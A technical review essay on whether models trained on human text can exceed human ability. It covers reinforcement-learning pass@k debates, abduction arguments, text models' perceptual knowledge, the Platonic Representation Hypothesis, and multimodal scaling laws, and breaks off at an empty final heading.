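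The best reply is that laboratory experiments are much slower than checking proofs. AlphaProof could collect a hundred million results because a computer can check a proof quickly. If each result took an hour in a laboratory, a hundred million would take one laboratory about 11,400 years. Simulators are faster, but they contain only the physics that people have put into them. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones, though they predict that it now can.

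### Does the training create ability or bring it out?

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every weight in DeepSeek's formula is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, so perhaps it just brings out abilities the model gained from pretraining on human text.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them with dozens or hundreds. Many attempts can reveal rare abilities, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in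 256 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that the trained models lost some solutions the original models could occasionally find.

Wen, Liu and colleagues replied later that year that many of those late successes were lucky. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one on about 23% of problems. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead. In *ProRL*, another 2025 paper, a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. The team reported gains on some puzzles that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

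The findings can all be true if short training on familiar mathematics mostly brings out existing ability, while longer training builds new skills from parts the model already had. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, so it can't show what the largest training runs do.

The dispute matters less than it seems to the question of a human ceiling. If a model pretrained on human text can solve a problem even once in 256 attempts, and most of the people who wrote that text could never solve it, then pretraining did not cap the model at their level. Raising a success rate from 1% to 60% is also a large gain in useful ability, whatever it is called.

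### Zahavy's missing jump

Tom Zahavy, who worked on AlphaProof at Google DeepMind, argues that models are structurally incapable of the abductive "jump" to new axioms. Abduction means inventing a new explanation for something surprising. He grants that models have mastered induction, which finds rules in data, and are fast mastering deduction, which works out what follows from given rules.

Zahavy's case study is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began, experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion, and the only known anomaly in Newton's theory was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learned by reducing prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce. It also could not have deduced the new axioms, because a deduction has to start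 from axioms. Zahavy thinks a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly have derived the rest. Einstein reached the key assumption, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, by imagining how it would feel to fall from a roof or ride in an accelerating lift. Zahavy therefore proposes giving models physically consistent, multimodal world models in which they can run such thought experiments.

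凤凰网 links this to LeCun's claim that text alone will never produce human-level AI, but LeCun's argument is about how much a child sees, while Zahavy's is about where new ideas come from. Zahavy also says that passive video is not enough. In his view, a video generator shows an apple falling because apples usually fall in its training data, and a model must be able to act inside the simulation, for instance by cutting the lift's cable. On his account, then, adding images and video to a language model would not supply the jump.

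Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, question whether a body, real or simulated, is necessary. They point to Max Planck, who in 1900 introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts without imagining any bodily experience. They also cite Yong Zheng-Xin's observation that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from quantum theory and a hypothetical particle that carries gravity. Their history is unreliable in places. They write that Planck had no dataset to compress, but he found his radiation formula by fitting new infrared measurements and only afterwards justified it with energy quanta. Planck's example still counts against Zahavy's argument, because neither step involved a falling observer. Balani and Panda think that models lack physical consequences for being wrong, but they have not tested whether adding them would help.

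Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, offers a counterexample. A model was given a diagram from work on gravitational waves and proposed that its central structure was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. It then checked the correspondence. Farmer treats this as a single documented case, which can refute the claim that models never do this but shows little about how often they can. Because the model was multimodal and the clue was a picture, the case is stronger evidence against the need for a body than against the need for images. Farmer proposes a benchmark that would test the model with the visual or the textual material removed.

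*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) formally tests one part of the jump. Its simplest puzzle describes a hidden set of objects with one entry point. Without further information, the natural answer is a set containing only the entry point. The puzzle then adds that the set has at most three elements, and that a certain operation must move something, undo itself when repeated and leave the entry point in place. The only solution is the entry point plus two elements that swap places. On larger puzzles of this type, three models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra constraints, and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them.

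So models can drop an obvious answer when the constraints exclude it. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints, and finding them was the hard part for Einstein. A fairer test would train a model only on text from before a discovery. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a step in that direction. According to its model card, it was trained on 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text and then, by reinforcement learning, on observations that 19th-century physics could not explain. It scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation. Here too, the researchers chose the anomalies. The training text was also tiny by current standards, so a failure would be weak evidence about larger models. Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" goes well beyond the evidence, but none of the replies shows a model finding, unprompted, the assumption that a whole science needed to change.

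### What no learner can get around

One ceiling remains, and it has nothing to do with imitation. Let F be a fact about the world, T all the text a model learns from, and M the trained model. If the model's only contact with the fact is through the text, then

$$I(F; M) \le I(F; T)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds for any network and any amount of compute. It is weaker than it looks, because T is all the text together. A model may combine a remark in one paper with a measurement in another and learn something that no author knew. But if nothing anyone has written bears on a fact, the model can only guess it.

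Developers can get past this bound by adding a source that provides the missing fact, such as a photograph or an experiment. A proof checker would not help with how dough looks as someone kneads it, because it contains no information about that. Images, audio and video can supply missing facts, but only those that cameras and microphones record.

Images and video do not by themselves solve the problem of imitation. Many multimodal models compute their loss only on text tokens, so they use images to predict words that people wrote. Even a model that predicts video learns to copy what the video shows, which includes human error when the video shows people using a skill, though not when it shows a glass falling. A model trained on a million hours of beginners playing chess would learn what a chessboard looks like but would still, by default, play like a beginner. To play better, it would need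 a vote among the players or a program that scores the games, and both work just as well on moves written as text.

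## What text-only models learn about sights, sounds and space

A text-only model cannot learn a fact that has left no trace in any text. To measure how much of what people see, hear and feel does leave a trace, researchers can test such a model for perceptual knowledge.

The simplest test is a questionnaire. People have rated thousands of words for qualities such as how strongly they bring a smell to mind, and a researcher can ask a model the same questions and correlate the answers. Two other tests examine the model's representations, the lists of numbers that encode its inputs internally. The first checks whether distances between representations match how different things seem to people, for example whether "red" is closer to "orange" than to "green". The second uses part of the data to fit a map from the model's representations to a known quantity, or to a vision model's representations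 of the same things, and scores the map on the rest. The map is usually linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, because a more flexible map might compute the answer itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

### Colours, directions and cities

In 2021, Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between colour words in text-trained models with distances in CIELAB, a colour space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look. The two sets of distances matched closely, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the result and recovered roughly the same layout from images, using only which colours tend to appear near each other. So the way people use colour words partly reflects how similar the colours look.

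The arrangement of colours relative to one another does not determine which colour is which, for the same reason that text alone cannot tell an alien which hand is the left one. Patel and Pavlick showed in 2022 that a large model needs little help to connect such words to what they describe. They wrote small grids as text with a mark in one cell, gave the model examples of grids labelled "left", and then asked about a grid where the answer was "right". They ran similar tests with colour codes. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 correctly named several directions and colours for which it had seen no labelled example.

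Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted linear regressions to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2's representations of their names. For the largest model, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in location. Writers state a lot of geography outright ("Lyon is south of Dijon"), so this shows that a model can assemble a map from scattered remarks, but not that it can recover facts nobody wrote down.

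*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) used 1,000 photographs and their captions to fit linear maps between language models and vision models that had learned from images without text. The match between the two kinds of model was weak in their early layers and strongest in the middle and later ones. Cutting the main objects out of the photographs weakened it a lot, and so did scrambling the captions when the map ran from photographs to text. Turning the photographs grey made no clear difference.

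He and colleagues conclude that the shared part concerns meaning, not surface appearance. That seems right, but if the match is just as good without colour, a high score is no evidence that the language model knows what colour anything is.

### How people and models rate words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used the questionnaire test on about 4,400 English words. More than 4,000 people had already rated such words on 18 scales. Seven scales cover qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, how large the thing it names is and how easy it is to picture. Six measure how much people experience the thing through each of the senses, including sensations inside the body. The other five cover actions with the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso.

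People disagree about such ratings, so no model could match everyone. Xu and colleagues therefore compared how well a model agreed with individual people against how well people agreed with each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no sign that the model did worse.

| Model | Learned from | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
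| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models never reached the benchmark on a sensory or movement scale in 22 tries. Their results on movement were especially poor, and one explanation Xu and colleagues offer is that people seldom describe movement.

The images' contribution is harder to determine. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that human raters associate closely with sight. The strength of that association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement across the 18 scales, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 was a newer model with other differences in training that OpenAI has not disclosed. It also improved on taste, where GPT-3.5's agreement with people fell short of the benchmark by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4's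 by 0.05.

Photographs carry hardly any information about taste, so GPT-4's improvement in taste ratings probably came mostly from text. If so, GPT-3.5 rated taste poorly because it had failed to learn information that text contains. The same could be true of some of GPT-3.5's other failures. All four models are several generations old.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is much bolder than the claim that text-trained models know about colour. They proposed that as neural networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on one statistical model of the world, whichever modality they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. If the hypothesis is right, a prisoner who has seen enough shadows can work out what cast them.

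If the hypothesis held in full, models would learn the same things from images as from text, only faster. Huh and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of data that pairs images with text may be that a model needs fewer examples. They also expect training on images to improve language models, with a given amount of image data substituting for some amount of text. The hypothesis therefore gives developers a reason to train on images, but it also counts against the idea that text-only training has a limit that only images can remove.

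They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. In it, a network learns by telling apart things that occur close together from things that do not, and ends up with representations f that satisfy

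$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

The left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are. The fraction on the right is how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance, and c is a constant. If dogs and leads occur together 20 times more often than they would by chance, the logarithm is about 3. The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share a picture or a description. The co-occurrence rates are then the same in pictures and in text, so both networks learn the same similarities.

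Real captions break that assumption, since "a dog on a lawn" fits millions of photographs. How often people mention things also differs from how often those things occur. For example, hardly anyone writes that a sheep is white. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and suggest that the amount of information two modalities share limits how closely their representations can agree. Agreement rose when they used longer captions.

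### A score for shared neighbours

Testing the hypothesis on real models requires comparing the lists of numbers they use to represent items, which have different lengths and no common units. The score therefore measures whether two models place the same items close together, instead of comparing the numbers directly.

Given five photographs with captions, we can use a vision model's representations to find which of the other four photographs is most similar to each one. We can do the same for the captions using a language model's representations.

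| Item | Nearest photograph | Nearest caption | Same item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Orange | No |
| Orange | Lemon | Lemon | Yes |
| Banana | Lemon | Orange | No |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Tennis racket | No |
| Tennis racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |

Two of the five agree, so the score is 0.4. Picking neighbours at random would give 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. The general version, called mutual nearest neighbours, compares the k nearest items instead of only one:

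$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here n is the number of items, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of the k items closest to item i. Identical arrangements score 1.

Using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues scored each pairing of a language model with a vision model by the average share of ten nearest neighbours that an image and its caption had in common. Language models that predicted text better scored higher against the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship, and better vision models also scored higher. But the top score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

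### From a thousand images to fifteen million

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used the same score but changed the number of items. With only 1,024 images to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because the set contains no better one. Suppose we add a basketball and a glass of orange juice to the toy example. The photograph of the orange is now closest to the basketball, while its caption is closest to the orange juice, so one of the two matches disappears.

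The match between vision and language models also weakened when Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million captioned images instead of 1,024. The score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Some fall is expected, because more candidates make any match harder. But when they compared two vision models, or two language models, on equally large collections, the scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.62.

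Agreement did persist when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, so that it always held the nearest 1% of items. The original study compared the nearest ten of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so it had measured whether models agree on broad groups, such as cars or birds, rather than on which car is most like another. The trend with scale also held only for broad groups. Among a million images, stronger language models matched the vision model better on the nearest 1%, but no longer on the nearest ten.

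Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 images. When they ranked models by tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average would have. The newer models still partly followed the line when ranked by how well they predict text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend holds for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even with such captions, vision and language models agreed with each other much less than two models of the same modality did.

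To test whether better captions could close the gap, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They ranked all pairs of photographs by similarity in each model and correlated the rankings. Agreement between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models, and captions longer than 100 to 250 words did not increase it further. When measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which depends mostly on the few main directions in which items differ, it was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models.

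Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model have the detail but organise it differently. The plateau supports this but doesn't prove it, because even 500 words leave out most of what a photograph contains. One of their results also fits poorly with the idea that the models disagree mainly about fine detail. When they ranked only photographs within the same category, agreement reached 77% to 85% of the vision models' level, higher than across the whole collection.

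### Shared relations, different distances

Similarity scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models using CKA and found that networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. Scores can also be high because researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. For models with 30 and 24 layers, this means picking the highest of 720 scores.

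Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this earlier in 2026. They shuffled the data so that each caption was paired with the wrong image, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data could produce. After the correction, agreement on near neighbours still rose with model size but most measures of overall similarity did not, so they concluded that models converge locally rather than globally.

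*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixed up two differences. The neighbour score depends on which items are close, while the measures of overall structure also depend on how close they are. The paper therefore tests overall structure in a different way. For each model, it connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, like roads between towns. The score is the share of links that the vision model's network and the language model's network have in common, regardless of the links' lengths. With the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models tested had significantly more links in common than shuffled data would give, and larger models generally had more.

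They then added distance back to both tests. Each shared neighbour or road counted in full only if the two models placed the items equally far apart, after adjusting for overall scale. Otherwise it received the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\left|\log d_{\text{image}} - \log d_{\text{text}}\right|}{\tau}\right)$$

where a smaller τ is stricter. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, the neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the road score kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

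A stricter rule has to lower the score, so the drop alone is weak evidence. The percentages are roughly what one would expect if the two distances differed by 15% to 20% on average, with some pairs much closer than that. Even 15% can be a large part of the available range, because most items in a space with hundreds of dimensions are about equally far apart. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. As models grew, they agreed more on which things belong together, but the improvement was much less clear for how far apart those things are. You et al. found the same pattern with video and text.

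Their result does not answer Koepke and colleagues' objection, because You and colleagues used the original 1,024 images. They show only that a set of relations among widely spaced items is shared.

### Agreement up to a rotation

While these tests all compare how models encode things, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how those encodings affect a model's output. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the model's internal numbers most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's set of directions into another's. A rotation keeps all angles and lengths the same, so it can succeed only if both sets have the same shape. They fitted the rotation on some words and tested it on others.

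In one test, researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's encoding of a photograph of a dog. The vision-language model then reported an elephant. When a picture showed two dogs side by side, the researchers could change the model's answer for one half without changing it for the other. This worked in 92% of trials across four language models, three of them text-only. However, the vision-language model had learned from images paired with text, so language may have shaped its visual encoding.

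Their test on image classifiers avoids that problem, because these networks learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories and never saw a word. Adding a rotated direction from a language model multiplied the odds of the matching category by about 20, and the transfer worked both ways for all 437 pairs of models. But on a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and the best linear map reached only 27%. "Agreement up to a rotation" therefore means that a rotation transfers most of what a linear map can, which is itself a small part of the full effect. About two-thirds of the transferred effect was also common to related categories, as if a push towards "beagle" had mostly raised the odds of dogs in general.

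The test failed for vision models trained on images without categories. Murphy and Brostow suggest that this kind of agreement appears only when a model has an output tied to meaning. But ImageNet's builders took its categories from a database of English nouns, so a classifier trained on it learns to divide the visual world roughly as English does. Some of the agreement may come from those categories rather than from the world itself, which would make it weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

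Two papers from October 2026 reach different conclusions about whether the remaining gap will close. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that no linear map can align vision and language representations, and that larger models will not remove the mismatch because it is a property of the data. They also found that vision-language models built from better-matched parts make fewer mistakes that people find surprising. Partial transfer by a rotation is compatible with their argument, because a map can preserve some of the structure without aligning all of it.

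In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that networks trained separately on two modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that both modalities show the same world and the training examples in each link the same states of it. Their networks learn to predict the representation of one view from another view of the same thing, instead of predicting the next token. A text encoder trained this way, with 109 million parameters, matched vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. If the result holds up, ordinary language models extract only part of the visual structure in text, and some of the gap between them and vision models comes from how they are trained rather than from their training data.

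### Knowledge that a model holds but does not use

Similar representations are evidence that two models group things in similar ways. They are weak evidence that the models represent the same details, since two models can group the same animals as birds but represent the appearance of each bird differently. They also do not show that a model uses the information when it produces an answer.

Usama and Chang tested this last point on 14 language models. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from one model's representations, whether that model would answer a question correctly, and then applied it to the other models. It was right 66% of the time. When they deleted the part of the representation that the classifier relied on, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers changed. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, there was little information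 to begin with, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, give better evidence that a text-only model can hold perceptual knowledge that it does not use by default. They gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption with an instruction to imagine seeing it, an instruction to imagine hearing it, or no such instruction. They averaged each model's internal numbers over the 128 tokens it wrote, then computed the nearest-neighbour score of these averages against a vision model trained only on images and an audio model trained only on sounds.

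Asking the largest model to "see" raised its score against the vision model and lowered its score against the audio model. Asking it to "hear" did the reverse. One caption read "Nasi goreng Pattaya", which is fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see, the model described rice, egg and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food.

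The benefit of the cue came from the text the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues measured the representation before the model had written anything, adding the cue lowered the score. Removing sensory words from the finished text also lowered it, so those words contributed to the benefit. They also had to be accurate, because adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse. This is still the coarse score, measured on about a thousand items, so a better match means that the model grouped foods with other foods, not that it represented the omelette accurately.

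Wang and colleagues also tested whether the cue improves answers. A vision-language model described a set of pictures in words, and a text-only model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions from the descriptions. Asking the text-only model to imagine seeing the scene raised its accuracy from 64.78% to 67.14%, a small gain of 55 correct answers. The cue did not improve answers to questions about arithmetic and translation. It can help a model use what it has learned about how such scenes usually look, but it can't supply details of a picture that the description left out.

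## How mixing modalities changes scaling laws

Similar representations are indirect evidence, because they don't show that training on images makes a model better at text. A more direct test is whether the loss on text falls further or faster when the training data also contains images, sound or video. Several groups have fitted scaling laws to mixed data, using formulas meant to separate how much the modalities help each other from how much they interfere.

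### Synergy and competition

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, proposed a formula for training on two modalities at once. They turned everything into tokens that a single model could predict. An image became 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and a second of speech became 50 codes from a codebook of 2,000. They also counted program code and the strings that chemists use to write down molecules as modalities. They trained models of 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters on single modalities and on seven pairs, such as speech and text, with half the tokens from each. The formula is

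$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} - S + A\,N^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the total number of tokens from both modalities, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one modality. The other constants are fitted for each pair.

The mixed model would match the average at the start if the modalities neither helped nor hurt each other.

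S, the synergy term, is the most that the two modalities can help each other through the information they share. It doesn't depend on scale.

The last two terms describe competition between the modalities. The first, $A\,N^{-\alpha}$, is the penalty for sharing one network between them, and it shrinks as the model grows. The second is the penalty for learning both in one training run, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. Competition was visible during training in one run with 2.7 billion parameters, where the model made no progress on speech for about 15,000 steps, though its average performance across both modalities kept improving. Such pauses were rarer in larger models.

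Suppose synergy lowers the average loss by 0.10, and the competition terms raise it by a total of 0.25 in a small model. Joint training then raises the average loss by 0.15. If a larger model and more data shrink the competition terms to 0.04, joint training lowers the average loss by 0.06. Synergy and competition cancel out at a point that Aghajanyan and colleagues call the competition barrier.

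For speech and text, the formula predicted that reaching the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model, over four times larger than any they had used to fit the formula, on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

The prediction succeeded, but it covers only one pair of modalities, speech and text. The test included no model between 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters, so it could not show exactly where the crossing happens. The 30-billion-parameter model was also trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla study had recommended about 20. The biggest problem for the strong claim is that the barrier concerns the average of the two losses. That average can improve because text helps with speech, even if speech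 makes the model slightly worse at text.

### The slope hardly changes

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models from scratch, most of them with 0.3 to 4 billion parameters. In their standard mixture, 45% of the data was images with captions, 45% was web documents with images among the text, and 10% was plain text. The models' average loss on these three kinds of data fell in proportion to $C^{-0.049}$, where C is compute. The published figure for GPT-3, a text-only model, is $C^{-0.048}$. In both cases, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.3%. (This simpler formula has no floor, so it can only describe the range of compute that the researchers measured.)

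The exponent was −0.061 for captions, −0.046 for the mixed documents and −0.042 for plain text. Loss on plain text fell a little more slowly than GPT-3's, but Shukor and colleagues took the figures for text-only models from earlier papers, which used different data. The comparison can therefore show only that the slopes are broadly similar, and is not good evidence that images slow down learning from text.

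They also estimated how to divide a compute budget $C$ between model size and data. The best model size grew as $C^{0.526}$ and the best number of tokens as $C^{0.473}$, compared with exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 in the Chinchilla study. They concluded that the best multimodal model for a given budget is larger than the best text-only model and needs fewer tokens. That conclusion is shaky because, when they refitted the law to random resamples of their runs, the model-size exponent had a standard deviation of 0.088, larger than the 0.066 difference between the two studies.

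Changing the mixture made little difference. Across four mixtures with 10% to 40% plain text, the loss exponent stayed between −0.046 and −0.049.

How the images entered the network also made little difference. The exponent was −0.0492 for early fusion, where image patches go almost directly into the main network, and −0.0494 for late fusion, which here means only that a separate encoder processes them first. Early fusion trained faster and used less memory. It also had slightly lower loss in small models, but the gap closed as the models grew. Late fusion needed more parameters to reach its best result with a given amount of compute.

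The starting point mattered more. Shukor and colleagues took a text model trained on over 2 trillion tokens and continued training it on multimodal data. Models trained from scratch caught up with it on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and mixed documents.

### Why vision wants more data

Tong and colleagues trained models to predict both text and images, and fitted a separate scaling law for each. Their training data consists of web text, video, captioned images and robot navigation clips in which the robot's actions appear as text. The standard network has 2.3 billion parameters, but each token uses only 1.5 billion of them because text and image tokens go through separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually. Both kinds of token share the attention layers, which combine information from different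 tokens.

To find the best model size, they fixed a compute budget and spent it on models of several sizes. Since compute is roughly 6ND, a larger model gets fewer tokens. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little data, so a plot of loss against model size is U-shaped. Tong and colleagues found the bottom of the U at several budgets and fitted

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1$$

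For language, the optimal model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.47, and the optimal number of training tokens as compute to the power of about 0.53. For vision, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. With 100 times the compute, the optimal model for language alone would be 8.7 times as large and trained on 11.5 times as many tokens. The optimal model for vision alone would be 5.5 times as large and trained on 18 times as many tokens.

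The usual loss formula, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, shows what this means. The split that minimises the loss has

$$a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

so b is larger than a when α is larger than β. In that case, the error from having too small a model shrinks quickly as the model grows, while the error from having too little data is more stubborn. Most of any extra compute should then go on data. Tong and colleagues' figures for vision imply that α is 1.7 times β.

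The reason vision behaves this way is less clear. One plausible explanation is that text is full of arbitrary facts, such as names and dates, which a model has to store in its parameters. Pictures are more repetitive, so a model may learn less from each image token. The frozen image encoder may also contribute, because it already does part of the visual processing with parameters outside the main network.

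Under the fitted exponents, the amount of vision data needed relative to language data grows as $N^{0.57}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. This ratio is 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at 1 trillion. Because a unified model can have only one size, the developer must either train too little on vision or spend more compute on language than is efficient.

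A mixture-of-experts design reduces the conflict. It replaces each feed-forward layer with many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers can then add parameters without adding compute per token. When the model had 16 times as many experts as each token used, the parameter and data exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for language, and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. The gap between the data exponents fell from 0.10 to 0.05. By the same arithmetic, the relative demand for vision data would be about 10 times higher at 1 trillion parameters, instead of 51 times.

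N here counts only the parameters that each token uses. A model can store what it needs for language in experts that are mostly idle, which leaves more compute for data. In one trained model, the router devoted more experts to text than to images, even though training encouraged it to use all experts equally. Shukor and colleagues also found that adding experts shifted the best use of compute towards data: the data exponent rose from 0.47 to 0.66.

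### What it costs to keep the same text loss

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues study how much more compute a developer needs to add images without making the model worse at predicting text.

They trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained each model on 250 billion text tokens plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, so the ratio of multimodal to text tokens, r, was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3.

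1. Count the compute spent on text, $C_{\text{text}} = 6ND_{\text{text}}$. Total compute is $(1+r)\,C_{\text{text}}$.
2. For each mixture, find the lowest text loss that any model size reached at each level of text compute, and fit

$$L_{\text{text}} = E + \left(\frac{C_c(r)}{C_{\text{text}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

   The floor E and the exponent β are the same for every mixture. Only the constant $C_c(r)$ can differ.

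3. Take a text-only model that used compute $C_0$, and set the mixture's loss equal to its loss. E and β cancel, which leaves

$$C_{\text{text}} = \Gamma_r\, C_0, \qquad \Gamma_r = \frac{C_c(r)}{C_c(0)}$$

4. Multiply by $1+r$ to get the total compute that the mixture needs.

If a developer added the multimodal tokens without changing the model or the text, the run would use $(1+r)\,C_0$, so $\Gamma_r$ is also the ratio of the compute required to the compute available in such a run.

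| r | $\Gamma_r$ | Total compute compared with text only | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.1 × 0.952 = 1.047 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.2 × 0.915 = 1.098 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.3 × 0.899 = 1.169 | 16.9% |

Suppose the text-only run used $10^{21}$ operations. At r = 0.2, the mixture would need 0.915 × $10^{21}$ operations for text and 0.183 × $10^{21}$ for multimodal tokens to reach the same loss. The multimodal data does seem to help a little with text, since the model needs 8.5% less text compute, but processing that data takes more compute than it saves. The text compute saved is about half of the compute used on multimodal tokens at r = 0.1 and 0.2, and 37% at r = 0.3.

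A developer who only wants to predict text should not train on images when the same compute could be used to train on more text. Adding images is easier to justify when text is scarce and compute is not, because a model trained on both learns more from the same amount of text.

Even that benefit may come partly or entirely from the extra text in the multimodal data. The data consists of captioned images and web documents with images in them, and the training loss is computed only on the words. To separate the effect of the images from that of the text, researchers would have to train a matched model on the same documents with the images blanked out.

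These percentages also correspond to tiny differences in loss. If the exponent is about 0.2, close to the value in *More Than Seeing*, a 4.8% reduction in compute corresponds to about 1% of the reducible loss. For a model with a loss of 2.3, of which 0.5 is reducible, the difference is about 0.005. Wu and colleagues also used smoothed training loss as a proxy for loss on unseen text. This is reasonable when a model sees each token about once, but it adds another source of error when measuring such a small effect.

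### When images count against text

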